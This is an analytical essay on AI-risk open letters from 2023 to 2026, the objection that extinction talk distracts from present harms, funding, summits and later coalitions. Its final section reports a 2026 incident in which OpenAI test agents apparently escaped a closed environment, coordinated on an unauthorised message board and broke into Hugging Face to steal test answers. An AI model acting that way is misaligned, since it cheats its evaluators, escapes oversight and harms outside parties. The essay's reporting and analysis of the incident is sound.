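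News coverage of extinction risk from AI did grow. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 and found more than 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that mentioned both AI and existential risk, with a clear rise from about 2017. She did not count articles on bias or labour, so her figures don't show whether coverage of those subjects fell. Nobody seems to have published a month-by-month comparison of both kinds of story before and after the two letters, which would settle the question.

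Article counts also do not show whose opinions reached readers. Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in *The New York Times*' AI coverage worked in commercial technology. Of all the people mentioned, only 3.5% came from civil society organisations. AI ethics scholars who felt ignored had a point, but the imbalance favours the industry in general, including executives who talk about productivity rather than extinction.

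### Who paid for research and campaigning

The two camps differ most in funding. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, gave the field about $400 million in 2025 and will give it around $1 billion in 2026. In 2023, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it spent an estimated $46 million on AI safety, though the two estimates count grants slightly differently. The bulletin's other entries bring the 2025 total to more than $500 million, but this counts some money twice because some funds give to others.

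Funding for work on present harms has grown too, but the increase came from philanthropies with much broader interests. In November 2023, ten foundations announced a joint initiative on democracy, rights and workers. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that they would invest at least $200 million. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says that they "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", which suggests that some of the money was already committed. Two years later, ten foundations, including some from the first group, pledged $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. That pledge also covers education and the arts, and it averages about $100 million a year, a quarter of what Coefficient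 Giving alone spent on AI safety in 2025.

A large funding gap does not show that one side took the other's money. Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances another of the large funds. Both funds were supporting AI safety years before the letters, and there is no sign that their donors would otherwise have paid for research on biased algorithms. The organisations most critical of the letters also kept their funders. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League a three-year grant of $1.33 million that month, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021.

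These grants rule out a collapse in funding, but they don't show what critics would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. A graduate student who could work on either fairness or runaway AI may also choose whichever has more funding, and a university may do the same when hiring. That would gradually move people from one field to the other even if no funder cancelled a grant. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

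Public money is different because a single government decides how to divide it. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced models, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics could hardly find a clearer case of a public body on AI risk leaving present harms aside, but ministers gave national security and crime as their reasons, and the new remit included fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms.

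### Bletchley Park and the Senate

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety eight days after the extinction statement. Nerlich's search found a headline in *The Times* about the United States joining it "to rein in 'existential' AI risk". The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Four of its discussions were about risks. Three dealt with misuse of the most advanced models, unexpected leaps in their abilities and loss of control over them. The fourth covered elections, bias, human rights, crime and all other effects such models might have on society.

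Two days before the summit opened, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak that it was a missed opportunity. They complained that it was closed to most of the people AI affects and focused on remote dangers, when workers were already losing their jobs because of algorithmic decisions. The civil society communique of November 2023 made much the same point.

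The organisers reasonably replied that they did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or automation, but that existing international processes and national laws were the best ways to deal with them. An escaped or weaponised system would threaten every country at once, so it is a natural subject for a summit, whereas one country can ban a discriminatory hiring tool by itself. But Britain was doing little about such tools at home. Its government had decided that spring not to introduce a new AI law for the time being, and the country still had no general AI law at the end of 2025.

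According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, including cyber attacks, disinformation and material that exploits children.

The United States Senate divided its attention more evenly. Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine private forums at which senators heard from executives, academics, unions and civil rights groups. One was explicitly about "doomsday scenarios". Five dealt largely with present harms: work, high-stakes uses such as lending and policing, elections, privacy and liability, and transparency and copyright. The other three were a general opening session, a forum on innovation and a forum on national security.

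The forums led to little legislation on either kind of risk. The plan that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024 was most specific about money, recommending at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence. If anything pushed present harms aside in the Senate, it was the wish to stay ahead of China, as Calo had predicted. Congress did pass a measure in 2025 that made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

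Governments elsewhere also gave extinction no clear priority over present harms. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models, soon after signing more than a dozen others on matters such as deepfakes and digital copies of actors. Colorado had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination that May. The European Union kept rules on hiring, credit and policing in the final version of its AI Act and added duties for the most powerful models. These few examples don't show how much time legislators spent on each subject, but they suggest that extinction did not dominate their attention.

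### Did the alarm help?

Some people think the letters made governments more interested in AI harms of every kind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another, so people should assume claims of distraction are false unless someone provides evidence. Richards and colleagues conceded that discussion of rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they feared that such an emotive subject might backfire.

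The sequence of events in 2023 fits this theory. On 30 October, five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered dangerous capabilities as well as discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who had warned that same month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Vice President Harris used the summit to announce the foundations' $200 million initiative. In a speech in London, she used the summit's vocabulary and audience to talk about present harms, asking whether a faulty algorithm that makes an old man lose his health insurance is not "existential for him".

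But the same events could have happened even if the letters made no difference. ChatGPT had a huge audience by early 2023, and governments would have had to respond to it anyway. Biden's officials had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022, before either letter, and the European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The only experimental support is the increase in immediate capability that Hoes and Gilardi found in February, which was not significant in June.

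The alarm has not lasted as campaigners wanted. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that messages about existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization", partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health. The political gains did not last either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending its measures on both discrimination and dangerous models.

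The broad form of the distraction objection therefore fails. People who hear about extinction do not stop caring about bias or jobs, and there is no good evidence that the letters reduced the total money or legislative effort devoted to present harms. A narrower form of the objection holds for summits and public institutes. A summit has a fixed number of sessions and seats, and a public institute has a limited remit and staff, so whoever defines the danger also decides what these bodies leave out. At Bletchley Park, governments put extinction and misuse first, and most groups representing workers and minorities had to object from outside.

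It is uncertain how far the extinction statement was responsible for that, because Sunak was already meeting the heads of the AI companies before it appeared. But the statement named no remedy, so officials had to decide what to do and whom to consult. A scholar who expected them to consult the companies first had a sound reason not to sign, even if the public was never going to forget about present harms.

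## 2025 and 2026: letters written without the company chiefs

The 2023 extinction statement proposed no remedy, and three company chiefs were among its most prominent signatories. The campaigners behind the next letters made more definite requests, without the chiefs. Between September 2025 and March 2026, they published a call for international limits on AI, a call to prohibit superintelligence, and a declaration of 33 principles. These texts addressed some of the objections from 2023 but also gave critics new reasons not to sign.

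### An agreement on red lines

In the first text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, more than 300 prominent people urge governments to "reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that every country would forbid under any circumstances. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call at a United Nations meeting in September 2025, according to a press release from the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025).

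Unlike the signatories of the extinction statement, these signatories said who should act and by when, but they did not say what governments should forbid. The organisers give examples in their FAQ but say the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Some examples concern future machines, such as systems that copy themselves without permission. Others concern existing harms, including mass surveillance, software that poses as a person, and sexual images of children.

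AI ethics scholars have studied surveillance for years, so its presence on the list is a change from 2023. But it may not stay there. The organisers report that the same six risks came up in every workshop they have held since the launch: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. That list omits surveillance, and neither list includes discrimination. Someone who signed because of the surveillance example could see diplomats drop it, since the signed text leaves the choice to them. The text mentions mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations", but not data workers or the copying of people's work.

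The organisers accepted signatures from the industry, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. The text says that red lines should build on "voluntary corporate commitments", and the organisers cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as red lines already in operation.

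Basing a treaty on the companies' own rules is practical, because the companies have written some of the most detailed thresholds. But a scholar who fears regulatory capture would expect capture to begin this way. The organisers' main safeguard is an independent body that would check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as OpenAI had also proposed in 2023.

Two think tanks, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, so people who had objected to the Future of Life Institute as a sponsor had less reason to object. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, did sign, as did the Center for AI Safety and Effective Altruism Sweden. Kate Crawford, a prominent AI ethics scholar who co-founded the AI Now Institute and works for Microsoft's research division, also signed. Her signature shows that a warning about AI "far surpassing" people no longer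 put off every scholar in her field, though we can't tell from it which parts of the text persuaded her.

The wording would still irritate Emily Bender. The signatories complain that AI systems "are being given more autonomy", a phrase that leaves out the companies that give it to them.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute published its own text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a month later, on 22 October 2025. The 30-word statement calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed safely and controllably.

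The second condition, public agreement, is new. In 2023 Seth Lazar and his co-authors wanted someone to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building such machines. The pause letter criticized unelected tech leaders but did not require public agreement before work resumed. Under the 2025 text, the public could refuse superintelligence even if all scientists agreed it was safe.

Tegmark has written that he personally offered the statement to the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies, and that none signed. He had wanted a text that separated people who hope to build superintelligence safely from people who do not want a race to build it at all, because both groups had signed the extinction statement. He did not have to exclude the executives, because he asked for something they would not accept. The new statement answers much of the 2023 complaint, because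 it would stop work on what several companies describe as their main goal.

Some people in the industry did sign. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed the AI company executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, along with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whom it did not name. Tegmark has described an employee of a leading company who wanted to sign but feared for his career. Tegmark offered to hold such people's names until enough of their colleagues had agreed. Company employees who did not sign may therefore have been held back by fear more than disagreement.

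The organisers still drew on what the absent executives had said. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported that the statement came with comments from well-known industry figures who had not signed it. Euronews (2025) quoted one of them, Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, as saying that "we shouldn't be inventing" superintelligence until someone can prove it is safe. In the Institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell supports his case by citing developers' own statements about the chance of extinction.

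The letter quotes executives to support its case, whereas critics in 2023 feared that scholars would lend credibility to executives. This helps the companies less, but a reader who thinks executives exaggerate the power of their products has no reason to believe those claims when campaigners quote them.

### How definite is the prohibition?

The statement is more specific than the extinction statement, but its key terms are still loose. On the statement's page, the Institute describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the press release, it needs to outperform them only at "most" such tasks. Meeting the broader definition could take years more development than meeting the narrower one, and a company could build a system that is banned under the press release's definition but allowed under the one on the page.

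The signatories also disagreed about what they were asking for. In the same press release, Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as a safety requirement, like the proof a drug company must supply before selling a medicine. Both readings would prohibit superintelligence until someone can prove it safe. Russell's reading would then allow development, but the proposal's text would also require the public's agreement.

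Tegmark answers the charge of vagueness by saying that politicians should first agree on the need for a ban and leave the legal wording to experts. He points out that people broadly agreed to outlaw child pornography before lawmakers settled who counts as a child. The comparison is reasonable, but people already knew what the worst cases looked like, and nobody has yet seen a superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that such a statement need not ask for a particular policy. He reported that Nate Soares, who leads an institute that has long warned of extinction, signed although he would have written something different. Soares did not want small differences to divide people who broadly agreed, and signatories of the pause letter had told Struckman and Kupiec much the same.

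"Public buy-in" is just as hard to measure, and the Institute has been careless with its own evidence. Its poll found that 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and that only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark described this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which seems to count everyone who did not choose the status quo, including people with no opinion. G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports that Anthony Aguirre, another of the Institute's founders, instead used 95% as the share of Democrats and Republicans who want AI regulated. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is already a clear majority.

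Some of the harms that the 2023 letters left out appear in a context paragraph above the statement, but the signatories endorsed only the 30-word statement itself. The paragraph lists "human economic obsolescence", lost civil liberties and national security before "even potential human extinction", which was the whole subject of the one-sentence 2023 letter. Neither the paragraph nor the statement covers data workers or training data.

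The statement drew many more signatories than the extinction statement. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement's page has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that came through the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute gives 134,015 in a list of its open letters. The counts may come from different dates.

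### The Pro-Human Declaration

The Institute changed its approach for its next text. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that Tegmark invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans in January 2026. They included church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics and progressive organisers, and none of them knew who else was coming. The Institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, called this "a very deliberate design choice", as she had noticed that companies tend to dominate such meetings because of their size and money.

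In 2017 the Institute had written 23 principles for AI research at a conference in Asilomar, California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had endorsed them. Aguirre told Nguyen that these former colleagues now ran large corporations that put shareholders before safety.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Institute published on 4 March 2026, has 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34. Unions were involved from the start. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped draft the declaration. The Institute's *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists as supporters the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the main American union federation.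 The federation itself did not sign, and Nguyen's article carries a correction on that point.

One principle repeats the superintelligence statement almost word for word. The rest cover topics from off-switches to family life, and the word "extinction" never appears. The organisers had practical reasons for the new emphasis. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, after lost jobs and damage to human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

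Four subjects matter most to the earlier objections. The table sets out how *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) treats them.

| Subject | What the principles provide | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Changes to work need democratic support, and everyone should share in the gains | The pay and treatment of people who label data or moderate content |
| Personal data | People can see, correct and delete their data, including in training sets | Permission before training, and copyright |
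| Monopoly | No monopolies, no bailouts and no exemption from oversight | Who should prevent or break up a monopoly, and how |
| Liability | Developers and deployers answer for defects, false claims and weak safety controls, and some executives could face criminal penalties | What counts as "catastrophic harm" |

The principles therefore do not address the concerns of data workers. The clause on work is about jobs that AI may transform, as was the pause letter's question about jobs. None of the principles would have raised the pay of data labellers in Nairobi or provided them with therapy.

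The clause only partly addresses concerns about training data. Someone who finds family photographs in a training set would have a right to remove them, which the $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic did not offer. A novelist would gain very little, because a published novel is not usually personal data. The right applies only after a developer has copied the material, so developers would not have to ask permission first. Deleting a photograph from a training set also does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. The clause's mention of "active systems" might oblige a company to retrain the model, but the clause does not explicitly require it.

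The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplement to the declaration. The institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and adds eight policies, including stronger labour rights, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. It also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and asks people to recognise the technology's limits, which is very close to what Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had written in March 2023. Only the supplement mentions discrimination. The declaration's 33 principles do not cover biased decisions about loans, jobs or parole, although this is probably the best-known subject in AI ethics.

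On other points the declaration comes close to the critics' position. Two of its principles address hype by requiring companies to describe their systems' capabilities honestly and making them liable if they misrepresent them. Another says that companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them", which responds to the complaint about regulatory capture. The declaration also says that nobody who deploys AI may use it as a "liability shield", which addresses Bender's complaint about the phrase "AI-caused harm".

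The extinction statement was too short to show what its signatories believed, and the declaration may have the same problem because it is too long. In the version dated to the New Orleans meeting, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so a person could sign it while rejecting several of them.

The declaration's website now lists Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, among its leading signatories. Microsoft builds its own models, so a scholar who signs today again shares a list with an industry leader. However, Suleyman had no part in the meeting, and the text he signed demands liability, independent oversight and criminal penalties for some executives. If Microsoft lobbies against such laws, critics will be able to cite his signature, which they could never do with Altman's on the extinction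 statement.

Meredith Whittaker also signed. She is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the messaging service Signal. She and Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute, which focuses on AI's present harms, and both have signed one of the newer letters.

### What AI ethics scholars said

Other scholars continued to object, but mostly to the idea behind the letters. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions, published its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in September 2025, a month before the superintelligence statement. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) call the Future of Life Institute influential but do not discuss any of its letters. They say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they find three faults in how longtermists reason about them.

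The first fault is determinism. People suppose that superintelligence might arrive, then treat its arrival as a fact and plan everything else around it. They stop asking whether anyone should build it. The second is false precision. A longtermist multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of people who would never live. A 1% chance of losing a trillion future lives then counts as ten billion lives, which is more than the present population, so no harm to people alive today can outweigh it. Yet the 1% is somebody's opinion about an event that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check with repeated tosses.

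The third fault is an illusion of neutrality. Almost everyone opposes extinction, so a campaign against it looks neutral. Loi and colleagues argue that in practice it prioritises harms that are easy to quantify over matters such as dignity and justice. They also suggest that the calculations undervalue slower routes to disaster. For instance, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They concede that only empirical research could show how common this bias is.

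Only part of this criticism applies to the letters that followed. A call to prohibit superintelligence is the opposite of determinism, because it treats the technology as something governments can choose to avoid, which is what AlgorithmWatch wanted. None of the three letters gives a probability or counts future generations, so the charge of false precision does not apply to them either. The third charge fits better. The organisers are proud of how widely people agree with them, and winning such broad agreement may have meant leaving discrimination out of the declaration.

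Gebru also objects to the premise. On 19 November 2025, four weeks after the superintelligence statement, she wrote that both utopian and dystopian stories about a "super intelligence" that does not exist are marketing stories that companies like to push. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Slams AI 'Superintelligence' Marketing* (2025) presents this as a warning to investors and does not connect it with any letter. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) reports that in May 2026 she criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for adopting "doomer" views, arguing that describing AI as godlike or demonic helps the firms that sell it.

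The chiefs of the leading AI companies refused to sign the October 2025 letter, probably because a prohibition on superintelligence would cost them far more than the publicity was worth. Their refusal weakens the suspicion that the letter was advertising, since they might have been expected to sign if fear of superintelligence were simply good for business. But the hype argument has always depended on how readers react, which the refusal does not show.

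The fullest discussion came on 4 May 2026 in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, an episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast (Bender and Hanna, 2026). They talked with Maréchal, who directs technology policy at a Northeastern University institute, about a panel on existential risk that Sanders had held the week before. The panel included Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to wipe people out. The three critics mocked much of what they heard but also made arguments.

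Maréchal objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. She said everyone in arms control knows that people decide how many bombs to build and when to use them, whereas the panel described the danger as coming from the machine and left out those who build it, sell it and profit from it. Hanna added that Krueger moved responsibility away from everyone who chooses to connect AI to important systems. Bender thought Krueger did seem to blame the companies, and that this might be how such campaigners had won over a senator who distrusts big business.

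The critics were responding to speakers, and some of their criticisms do not fit the declaration published two months earlier. Hanna accused Tegmark of caring about an imaginary scenario and "not at all" about the concentration of power. One of the declaration's five sections is about concentrated power, though her description may fit his remarks that evening. The closest anyone came to discussing the declaration itself was Hanna's joke about the word "pro-human".

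### Sharing a list with Steve Bannon

Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist and now the host of a far-right talk show, signed both the superintelligence statement and the declaration. So did the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Tegmark told the Sanders panel that he liked to call the movement the "Bernie to Bannon coalition". Hanna's response was "endless screaming".

The objection resembles the one about company chiefs. A scholar who has spent years documenting harm to immigrants or black defendants may not want to make Bannon look like a responsible voice on technology. Press coverage gave such scholars reason for concern, since Gizmodo built its headline around Prince Harry and Bannon, and Dawn named Bannon first in its opening sentence. The Institute encouraged this coverage by advertising the unlikely pairings itself.

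On the podcast, Maréchal admitted that she did not know what Bannon thinks about superintelligence. Her main argument was that sharing an opponent does not make two groups allies. She said Sanders knows that the technology industry does harm, sees effective altruists fighting the industry's right wing, and wrongly concludes that they must be his friends. Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement that provides much of the money for AI safety, and Maréchal pointed out that it was also putting large sums into fellowships, think tanks and congressional primaries, which gives people in Washington a motive to accept this reasoning.

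She made the wider case in an essay published the same day, *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (Maréchal, 2026), which does not mention the letters either. She argued that experts can no longer judge a policy apart from the government that will carry it out. Her example is online age checks, which she wrote could be debated sensibly under a government that respected privacy. She would reject them completely under the Trump administration because officials could use the data to persecute their opponents. She called bipartisan business as usual "appeasement at best".

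Maréchal's objection applies to the declaration's proposals as well as its signatories. Several of its principles protect children from chatbots, and a company cannot treat children differently unless it knows which users are children. A prohibition on superintelligence would likewise need inspectors with access to data centres and research records. People who trust the government may see these requirements as details, but those who share Maréchal's view of it would want to know who the inspectors work for. A coalition that includes Trump's former strategist is unlikely to agree on who that should be.

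The organisers argue that broad support gives the letters their force. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could perhaps have pressed for child safety alone, but lawmakers would be more nervous if it joined with other unions, religious groups and some of its usual opponents. Aguirre thought only the American government could have restrained the companies, and it had taken their side. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show who attended the meeting, compared AI to poison in the water supply, which people oppose whatever their party. Ben Cumming, the Institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader were all fighting for the same thing.

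This is a strong argument about power. AI ethics scholars had warned about biased and invasive systems for a decade, and Maréchal herself writes that companies and policymakers mostly ignored such warnings. A senator can disregard a letter from professors more easily than one from teachers, actors and evangelical churches in his own state. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to the other signers' views, such as Bannon's on immigration or Weingarten's on schools.

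But a coalition this broad can act only on what its members agree about. Nguyen reports that 94% of those present in New Orleans approved even the least popular principle. A clause on racial discrimination might well have won less support than that, though the discussions were confidential and nobody has said whether anyone proposed one. Javorsky said she kept hearing at the meeting that people would "not have the luxury of debating" other issues if they got this one wrong. Many scholars had objected in 2023 to the idea that extinction comes first and the rest can wait. They could find the same idea here, in friendlier words and from people who had come to New Orleans for quite different reasons.

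Some progressive groups have suggested to Maréchal that they work with AI safety campaigners and persuade them to care about discrimination too, since the same policies would reduce both dangers. She replied that this is impossible because one of the dangers is "made up". She dismisses the idea too quickly. A rule that makes developers liable for the harm they cause works the same way whether the harm comes from biased software or a runaway machine, and Bender and her co-authors supported several of the Institute's proposals in 2023 without accepting its reasons for them. Hanna made a better argument, that the time spent on California's failed bill on catastrophic risk had crowded out laws on discrimination, labour and training data. But the governor signed many other AI bills shortly before he vetoed that one.

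### The same convenor, and a ban on something that may never exist

The Institute changed its guest list but was still the sponsor. Tegmark sent the invitations to New Orleans, and the Institute wrote the preamble and put its name beneath it. It also paid for the polling and for an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states. The unions helped with the drafting, but that at most partly answers the 2023 objections to the Institute's priorities and donors. The Global Call shows that other organisations can lead such a campaign, though many of the same people signed it.

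The other objection that no rewording could remove is that a ban on superintelligence implies that superintelligence is possible. On the podcast, Krueger said he would be surprised if it took 20 years to arrive. Bender replied that she thinks it will never happen. In her view, a ban would have nothing to prohibit and, like the pause, would leave existing products on sale. It would also show the public that thousands of experts believe the companies' account of where their products are heading.

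One signatory replied to this in Asia Times that superintelligence "isn't just hype", because companies have made it their goal and invested hundreds of billions of dollars in it. The investment proves that companies are serious about the goal, but people have spent fortunes on things that could not work. A better reply is that governments can forbid an attempt without knowing whether it would succeed. The organisers of the Global Call cite the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning, which governments adopted although nobody had shown that they could clone a person. But scientists had already cloned sheep, so governments had reason to take the possibility seriously.

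Krueger and Hanna disagreed mainly about whether today's AI provides a similar reason. Krueger told the panel that the leading companies use AI to write almost all of their code and are trying to automate their research as well. Hanna dismissed this and asked for evidence, adding that high scores on coding tests are weak evidence of how well AI does real work. Her point about tests is reasonable, but Krueger was closer to the truth about the work, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. That does not prove that superintelligence is possible, but it makes it hard to defend calling it "made up".

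The organisers also added hype of their own. The Institute says in both the superintelligence statement's context paragraph and the declaration's preamble that AI tools people can control could bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", presumably to show that it is not against technology. But a scholar who thinks that companies oversell their present products will not be glad to see campaigners repeat the companies' claims. The distinction between good tools and a forbidden superintelligence also leaves today's chatbots among the approved tools.

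The declaration reduces this problem because only one of its 33 principles names superintelligence. Someone who regards superintelligence as a marketing story could accept most of the others, but signatories must endorse all 33. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute dealt with this by attaching its own statement, an option that few individual scholars are likely to get.

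## 2026: company warnings and AI incidents test the objections

The 2023 letters warned about machines that nobody had built, so critics could call the danger speculative and neither side could test it. By 2026, AI companies were warning about specific models they had built, and outsiders could examine some of them. In July, one company's AI agents attacked another company. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser.

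### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), some of the flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access, with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could fix their software before anyone attacked it.

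Three days later, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gave a general reason to distrust frightening accounts from AI companies. OpenAI had published one about GPT-4 that left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. The essay suggested that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy". In May, Emily Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Tech Policy Lab, she thought the warnings distracted from environmental destruction and exploited labour.

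Bender was talking about company warnings in general. Her remark, when applied to Mythos, contains a claim about evidence, which outsiders could check, and a claim about attention, which could be true or false regardless of the first.

The research group Epoch AI checked the evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both. On an index combining about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests, but some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests that both models had nearly mastered.

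The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending much more on looking for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities weren't just hype.

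Some of this evidence came from Anthropic or its partners, but Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, ran its own tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute calls Mythos "a step up over previous frontier models". On one of its simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed each time. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

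Opinion did not divide neatly between the two camps. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on risks from AI and had published a video about Mythos within days of the announcement. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered his own question with "I'm 50/50 on that".

By June, it was no longer fair to call Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws "unsubstantiated", though the word was still partly fair for its claim about finding them. Bender's suspicion was reasonable in one respect, because a company that withholds a model as dangerous also prevents most researchers from checking whether it is. Melanie Mitchell had made a similar complaint in 2023, when nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could repeat the *Sparks* experiments. In 2026 a public institute could run its own tests, but most academics still had to rely on other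 people's results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of the models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. The two were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own testing.

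OpenAI published its findings on 26 August alongside reports from two independent research firms, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). One firm was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

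METR had documented dozens of other incidents in which agents at the major AI companies clearly acted against their developers' or users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes. The attack was unusual for its size and for having an outside victim.

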